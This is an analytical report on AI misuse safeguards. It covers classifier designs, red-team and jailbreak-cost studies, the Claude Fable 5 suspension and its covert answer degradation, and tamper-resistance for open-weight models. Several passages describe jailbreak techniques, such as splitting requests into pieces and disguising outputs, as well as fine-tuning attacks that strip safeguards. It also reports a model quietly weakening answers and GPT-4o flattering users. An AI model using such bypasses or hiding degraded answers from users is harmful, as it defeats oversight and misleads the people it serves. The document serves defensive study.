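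One report did seem to succeed at first. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after each flag. A filter can fail in the software that acts on the classifier's flags, even when the classifier is right.

The prototype was also far too strict to release, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with a much longer list of allowed content and a smaller model as the base for the classifiers. They tested it automatically on synthetic jailbreaks aimed at chemical-weapons questions. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86%, with only Claude's own training as a defense, to 4.4%. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations,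 an increase that was not statistically significant. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more compute.

The 3,000 hours of human testing and the 0.38-point rise in refusals thus come from two different systems. Summaries that cite these figures together make the early classifiers look both harder to break and less prone to refusing requests than any single version was shown to be.

In February 2025, Anthropic put Claude 3.5 Sonnet online, guarded by Constitutional Classifiers, and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying, in more than 300,000 chats. Four participants got through all eight questions, none of them in the first five days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. Another's method was borderline because it had to supply parts of one answer.

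The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone following dangerous instructions would have to try them to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal use it could have updated them or investigated people who kept setting them off. But a determined attacker could take longer than the week participants had.

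### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the early design. One broke a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. The other had the model answer in disguised language, which the output classifier misclassified because it checked the answer without the request that explained the disguise.

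Both kinds of attack tend to make the model less competent. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. This loss offers some protection, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance even less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates each part of the answer together with the request. It was harder to evade, but the safeguards required 50% more computation because a larger model had to process the answers.

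To reduce the compute needed, Anthropic put a lighter classifier in front. This first stage passes suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier rather than refusing them itself, so many false alarms are acceptable. Suppose the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on 10% of traffic, which is roughly what Anthropic reports. The average compute is then 1/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.43 of what running the second stage on everything would take. More efficient software and newer models brought the total saving to a factor of 5.4.

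In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads Claude's activations, which the model has to compute anyway. If *a* is the list of activations at some token, the probe computes

*p* = σ(*w*·*a* + *b*),

where training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In an example using models from Google's Gemma family, Cunningham and colleagues work out that a probe on the 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

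A single odd word can make a probe's score jump, so Anthropic averaged the score over 16 tokens during training. It also adjusted the loss so that the probe could give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

The probe also tends to make different mistakes than a classifier that reads text, probably because it uses different information. For the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe sends to the second stage, the final system therefore uses a weighted sum of both scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

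The table compares the designs. In it, a "serious weakness" means an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 test queries | 730 |
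| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 380 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 360 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 500 |

The final system uses about 43 times less compute than the exchange classifier (150/3.5), which Cunningham and colleagues report as a saving of "over 40x". The exchange classifier used the most compute of the four, though, and the saving over the original pair of classifiers is about 29-fold. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model, down from 23.7%.

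The refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 per million requests, comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (December 2025 to January 2026) while the classifiers ran in the background. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate could be lower.

Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% (3,800 per million) it reported in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own implementation of the older design on production traffic, they measured 730 per million, which makes the drop about 32%. The two intermediate designs also refused fewer requests than the final one. Most of the final version's improvement was in using less compute.

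The last design may also be harder to break than the first, but the counts are too small to be sure. If the two were equally hard to break per query, a split of 13 to 1 or better in favour of the last one would still occur about 15% of the time, given how many queries each received. The testers also faced different questions in different campaigns.

### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final version, and Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak. They define this as a single attack that gets answers to all eight questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. The score is the number of items an answer covers on a checklist that a language model writes for each question. The one serious weakness in the table, which took 30 hours to find, let testers get answers to at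 least six of the eight questions but did not count as universal.

The result also depends on who was testing. Paid testers had found no attack on the earlier two-stage design that got every question answered in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Testers like the ones Anthropic recruited could still find a universal jailbreak after 1,736 hours without a success. If they found them at a steady average rate of one every *h* hours, the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours would be e^(−1736/*h*), which is 5% when *h* is about 580. The test is therefore good evidence against jailbreaks that take this group a few dozen hours to find, but weak evidence against any that take a thousand. In February 2026, an automated attack succeeded against filters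 of this kind.

### Outside estimates of the effort

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures safeguards by how long the institute's experts need to break them. The institute compared how two leading systems, released six months apart, handled requests for help with biological misuse. A universal jailbreak for the first took ten minutes, because a publicly known method worked. The second required a new method and took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

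It doesn't name the two systems, so the increase can't be credited specifically to Constitutional Classifiers. It does list them among the extra layers of protection that companies had added before safeguards improved, along with better refusal training and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. Greater model capability alone explains little of the improvement. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

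In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the effort in dollars in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The team tried each attack on a few harmful requests and ran the full test only on the attacks that did well. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 requests in any one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

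| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are averages, the amount spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, and many of those found may be variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost to an attacker who stops at the first success, as

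(price per attempt) × (attacks tried before one succeeds) × (attempts per attack),

with an adjustment for near-duplicates. That gave $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area and leaving out biology. The order of the models stayed the same.

The figure for Claude and GPT is a lower limit. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would, so an attacker searching at random should expect to need at least about 330 attempts. The limit depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, so ten times as many failed attacks would have raised it about tenfold with no change in the models.

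*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, says the figures measure how hard it is to find an attack with FAR.AI's own tools, and that a clean result does not certify a model as secure. The costs cover model use but not the attacker's time. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that learn from the target's responses, which they expect to work better against strong defences. Claude Fable 5 had returned to service only two weeks earlier, after the US government restricted it because of a bypass of its cybersecurity safeguards, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

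FAR.AI's two clean results are compatible with the institute's finding that it could break everything it tested, because FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance, while the institute's experts adapt theirs to each system. Seven hours of an expert's time at, say, $200 an hour would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,000. The two groups tested different models, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that FAR.AI's limit is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would have to spend.

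### Why cost is a better measure than a verdict

Someone found a universal jailbreak for every system the institute tested, but it took ten minutes for one system and seven hours for another. Many more people can carry out the first attack than the second, because anyone who can search the web may find a published method, while few people can invent a new one. Calling all of these systems "broken" hides that difference. Calling a system "secure" is no more informative, since it may only mean that the testers stopped too early.

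A longer attack also gives the provider more chances to notice it. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge had more than 300,000 chats with the system and found only one universal jailbreak.

Once someone publishes a jailbreak, though, others can copy it with almost no effort until the provider fixes the weakness. Suppose a jailbreak takes 30 hours to find. If it works for one day, the finder has spent 30 hours for a day of access. If it works for 60 days, that falls to half an hour of work per day of access, and even less per person when others share it. Fixing weaknesses quickly can therefore matter as much as having a strong filter.

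These figures for attackers' effort also go out of date. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's testing, Davies (2025) said that attackers had developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. An attack that takes an expert seven hours today may take a program a few minutes once somebody automates it.

A filter that costs $14,000 to beat would achieve little if an attacker could get equally useful help with a weapon from another model that cost $58 to beat. The stronger filter is worth most when the model behind it can do something dangerous that models cheaper to attack can't. The institute makes a similar argument for guarding the most capable systems well. Others will eventually build the same abilities more cheaply, but strong safeguards can delay misuse while governments and companies prepare.

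### Why narrow topics are better protected

Davies reported that the institute took about five hours to break one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. This is partly because a classifier covers only the subjects its developer chose. Anthropic built these classifiers to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A request for help with fraud, for example, has to get past Claude's trained refusals and any other checks Anthropic runs, but not past these classifiers.

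Developers could write longer lists, but the need to let harmless requests through limits how strict a filter can be. Suppose a provider is willing to refuse 0.05% of all traffic by mistake. If legitimate questions about dangerous pathogens make up 0.1% of traffic, a pathogen filter could wrongly block half of them and stay within that limit. If legitimate programming questions make up 10% of traffic, a programming filter could wrongly block only one in 200. The pathogen filter can therefore block doubtful requests, while the programming filter has to let most of them through.

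Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals only slightly on average across all traffic, but more noticeably on chemistry questions. A chemist may therefore run into the filter often, even if most users never do.

FAR.AI's results also varied by topic. Its random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, including the two that failed in every other area. Even the expert-chosen attacks produced none for biology in Grok 4.5, compared with ten in its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

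Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology because the same skills serve attack and defence. A company that wants to fix flaws in its software and a criminal who wants to exploit them may send a model the same request to find them.

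## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with exceptional hacking skills, to the general public and relied mainly on classifiers to prevent users from accessing those skills. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users because researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass the safeguards.

### One set of weights, two products

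On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. The two products have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of test results. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, on tests such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). But Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests.

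Claude Fable 5 used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to be strict and said they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The share of requests that triggered them could be much smaller. If each request independently had a 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of sessions with 50 requests would include at least one answer from Opus 4.8.

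Both products had the same weights, so refusals trained into the weights can't explain the gap between them. The public was using a model that could do the dangerous work, with classifiers meant to block that work. This let Anthropic adjust the classifiers for different groups. For example, it planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable without the biology classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones. However, anyone who got past the classifiers would reach the full model, and anyone who stole the weights could run them without the classifiers. Anthropic kept the pairing for version 5.1, which it released in September.

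Anthropic had other defences too. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests and looked for patterns of misuse afterwards. It also required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Another partner sent Fable harmful single-message requests, both plainly worded and combined with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. This test is good evidence that Fable resists attackers who copy published methods, but weaker evidence that it resists those who invent their own.

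### The downgrade that users could not see

One of Fable's safeguards applied to requests about building the most advanced language models. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful without telling the user. According to the system card's original description, quoted in Willison (2026), the methods included changing the prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations to steer its behaviour, and training a small set of extra weights. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

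Anthropic said it worried that Claude would speed up other developers, who might build similarly risky systems without comparable safeguards. But researchers were furious that Anthropic had hidden the restriction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called it "secret sabotage".

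Anthropic apologised on 10 June, a day after the launch, and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 from that week, and that developers using Claude through their own software would get a reason for each refusal. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also gave a national-security reason for the restriction, saying it did not want Claude to help adversaries improve their AI chips.

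Anthropic's concern about other developers was a reason to restrict these requests, but not to hide the restriction. The best argument for hiding it is that attackers who see a block know to try another wording. The automatic grader in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge helped participants in a similar way. A plausible but weaker answer doesn't alert attackers to the restriction.

This argument was weak in Fable's case because Anthropic had announced the policy. A rival laboratory with something to gain would know to compare Fable's answers with another model's, or to ask questions whose answers the laboratory already knew. An ordinary engineer was much less likely to have read the relevant paragraph of the system card.

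Hiding the safeguard also made its mistakes hard to correct. Someone whose harmless request is visibly blocked can complain or use another model, but someone who gets a quietly weakened answer may put it into a product, and Anthropic never hears about the false positive. Users whose requests were never flagged would also have reason to wonder whether a bad answer had been deliberately weakened. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes a similar objection from Lambert, who called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned".

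In the notation used earlier, the hidden safeguard made the system return *g(x)* instead of *f(x)* for requests on a certain subject, and *g(x)* was meant to look like an ordinary answer. This resembles a backdoor, although Anthropic disclosed the rule and may have applied part of it outside the model's weights. As with a backdoor, customers could not have learned from ordinary tests how the model behaved on that subject.

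In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work but considers hiding the restriction a serious mistake. That seems right, at least when false positives are likely and the people affected have honest uses for the answers. A visible notice would not resolve the complaint from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while denying others the same help.

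Visible fallbacks also made independent testing harder, because testers were no longer measuring a single model. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming test, so Fable's score on that test would at least partly measure Opus 4.8.

### The export order and the suspension

Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reconstructs what happened next from press reports and her own sources. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that the company's researchers had got Fable to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow.

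Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it included Anthropic's foreign employees.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Because the models were hosted, Anthropic could do this without any action by users.

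Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable when it went offline. French politicians argued that the suspension showed the danger of depending on infrastructure that another country can switch off.

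On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release.

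### What the replacement classifier fixed

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but too little to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, with a notice.

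Anthropic did not say how many cases it tested or how much they differed from the examples used in training. Even if the figure is accurate, it applies to one technique. Let *q* be the share of attacks that use the known technique and *b* the share of all other attacks that the safeguards block. The overall share blocked is then

0.99*q* + *b*(1 − *q*).

Suppose *b* is 50%. If nine attacks in ten use the known technique, the safeguards stop about 94% of attacks. Once attackers learn that the technique no longer works, they will try something else. If only one attack in ten still uses it, the safeguards stop about 55%. As *q* approaches zero, the overall rate approaches *b*, which the test of the known technique didn't measure.

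A more informative test would leave whole families of jailbreaks out of the classifier's training and measure how many of them the classifier blocks. Even that test can't include methods nobody has thought of. FAR.AI's 1,500 prepared attacks produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports one that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

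Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

Some of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's classifier also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but close to the behaviour the company most wants to block. An attack may then get into the margin without reaching anything dangerous. Fable's margin was already wider than those of earlier models. Anthropic can later narrow it, much as it did with the biology filter in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules behind that filter with advice from experts and retrained it to allow more harmless work.

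The main outside support for the repair comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, applies the praise only to the new safeguards. If it covers both, as Anthropic's wording suggests, it doesn't show how much the repair improved the safeguards. This report also has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's assessment, without test results.

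### Could weaker models have done the same?

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says it repeated the work with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work and not to any ability unique to Mythos.

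Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

But David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. He said they reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of ability.

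Anthropic and the officials may have been judging different risks. Anthropic's comparison is a good answer to how much harm the code in Amazon's report could do, because an attacker gains little by getting code from Fable if weaker models can write it too. But officials may have cared more about what else the same technique could get Fable to do. Its use on an easy task does not show that it would fail on a hard one. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, which would resolve that concern if outsiders could confirm it.

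If Anthropic was right that the bypass was harmless, the repair added little security against what Amazon had demonstrated. The new classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities, so a user could get much the same help as before unless Opus's own safeguards stop it. The repair would matter more if the technique could have done more than Amazon showed, or if the classifier helped to catch related attacks.

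None of these accounts included the text of Amazon's report or the government's order, so outsiders can't repeat the tests, judge how narrow the technique was or see what legal and technical reasons the government gave. Anthropic said the letter it received had no specific details of the security concern.

Accounts of the negotiations also differ. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national-security threat, while White House officials said they had spent hours asking it to cooperate. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of using the same jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

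### A severity scale and a bug bounty

Anthropic argued that companies and governments needed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It asks four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
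- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can attackers obtain the technique?

The total score determines a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the first answer scores zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

The first score depends on when someone finds the jailbreak. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same result would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

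By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would also score zero, since weaker models could do the same work. An official who thought the bypass could reach Mythos-level skills would score it higher. The scale would have made this disagreement clearer in June, but resolving it would still have required shared evidence about what the bypass could do.

Anthropic's published list puts exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable's classifiers are supposed to block, yet the company described the behaviour in Amazon's report as routine and defensive. A rule based on the type of task can classify the same output differently from a scale based on added ability.

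In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released version 1.0 of a similar scheme. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two strikingly similar but has no confirmation that one was developed from the other. The Forum's scheme also scores four factors, each from zero to three, and treats the gain in ability as the most important. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scheme before then.

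Anthropic also opened a bug bounty for Fable on HackerOne, a website where security researchers report flaws. A bounty gives people who find new jailbreak techniques a reason to tell the developer first. No results were available when Anthropic announced the programme. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) notes that OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT did not accept jailbreaks at the time.

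## Safeguards in models whose weights anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model can't take back copies that people have downloaded. Anthropic, by contrast, could withdraw Claude Fable 5 from everyone at once because it hosted the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI put the old version back. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people now download it over three million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to switch to it.

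Users can also leave out any classifier that comes with the weights. The developer never sees their requests, so it can't spot misuse or close an account.

Unless the chips themselves contain controls, any safeguard against a user who doesn't want it has to be in the weights, which that user can change. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make removal require a lot of both.

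### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Ordinary safeguards are easy to remove, as Wang and colleagues showed by training on 100 harmful examples. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build a safeguard that would survive such training. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), simulates the attack before the developer releases the model.

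The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by making it unlearn a dangerous subject. Training then runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the software fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures how much dangerous capability the copy has regained and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The outer loop repeats 750 times, with different attacks.

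Let *θ* be the weights the developer will release and *A(θ)* the weights after an attack *A*. TAR looks for the *θ* that minimises

*λ*₁ × (average of *R(A(θ))* over the practice attacks) + *λ*₂ × *K(θ)*.

*R* measures how well the attacked model does on the dangerous subject, so a low *R* means the attack failed. *K* is a penalty for losing ordinary abilities. The numbers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much each part counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used *λ*₁ = 4 and *λ*₂ = 1.

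The penalty *K* is itself the average, over harmless texts *x*, of

*ℓ(θ, x)* + ‖*h(θ, x)* − *h(θ₀, x)*‖².

Here *ℓ* is the usual loss for predicting the next token, *h* is the model's activations on the text, and *θ₀* is the model as it was when TAR began. The second term penalizes the squared distance between the new activations and the old ones, which keeps the model's internal processing of harmless text close to what it was.

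It is impractical to calculate exactly how a small change in *θ* would alter all 64 of the attacker's steps, so TAR treats those steps as a fixed shift *δ*, with *A(θ)* = *θ* + *δ*. It then computes the change that would lower *R* at the attacked weights and applies that change to *θ*.

The choice of *R* mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious option, making the attacker's training loss as high as possible, the model learned to raise the loss sharply during the attacker's first few steps, after which the attack recovered and succeeded. They did better by maximising the entropy of the attacked model's predictions on dangerous text, which pushes it towards choosing tokens at random. Eventually, the practice attacks failed from beginning to end.

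TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. The figures after attack are averages over all the attacks.

| Subject | Original model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best other defence after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
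| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

This was a large improvement on earlier defences, but an attacker can use whichever attack works best. If 22 of the 26 biosecurity attacks had achieved nothing and the other four had restored all the lost knowledge, the average would have been about 35%, close to the actual figure. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was weaker against some attacks unlike those simulated during training, including methods that train only a small set of added weights.

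TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks from a standard set succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the same model with ordinary refusal training.

Such defences have performed worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but independent attackers have found that the best methods withstand at most several hundred training steps.

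### Leaving the knowledge out

A model that has unlearned a subject may still have most of the knowledge in its weights, which would explain why a little fine-tuning brings it back. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats.

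The filter has two stages. A language model first extracted a list of telltale terms from 24,453 specialist biology documents. Software then searched all the training data for those terms, which is fast and takes little computation. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier identified which of the remaining documents were actually about the unwanted subject. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

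For the main body of training text, the team removed every document that the word list flagged, 8.42% of the total, for both filtered models. It used the second stage, the classifier, for only one model, on the last 50 billion tokens, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier therefore classified nearly half of the documents flagged there as harmless. The main result comes from the word-list filter, which was blunt and removed a lot of ordinary science.

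The standard four-choice test of this knowledge can overstate what a model knows, because a program that always picks the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

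The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology papers, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still did poorly on the test, and they resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those methods, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text.

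The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used 0.06% as much text as the model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot, and anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run 10,000. They suggest that getting good training material would be harder for an attacker. The research dataset they used, along with its test questions, cost its makers over $200,000 and covers only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Nobody has measured how much real material an attacker would need, so this protection is plausible but unproven.

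Filtering did not visibly harm the models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, a much better result than TAR's. But the models were small and were not trained to compete with others of their size. Filtering might weaken a stronger model in ways that these tests are too easy to reveal, particularly in medicine or biology.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. One test used 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented them from doing so, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

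How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model. But experts know better than novices what to look for, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test in large models. If so, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would be less useful to an attacker than one that has it, even with a search engine.

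Filtering out toxic text has worked less well, and other researchers found that it sometimes made models easier to push into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no special knowledge. Leaving out virology papers may therefore limit what a model can explain, but it won't make the model refuse to write a threatening letter.

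Researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, in the hope of confusing an attacker. This added no clear protection, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers speculate that the fake papers taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

### TamperBench

Research teams had each been choosing their own attacks and measures, which made defences hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to imitate a developer who weakens a safeguard by accident. Six deliberately fine-tuned it on harmful data, including one that planted a backdoor. The ninth altered the model's internal representations while it ran, without changing the weights.

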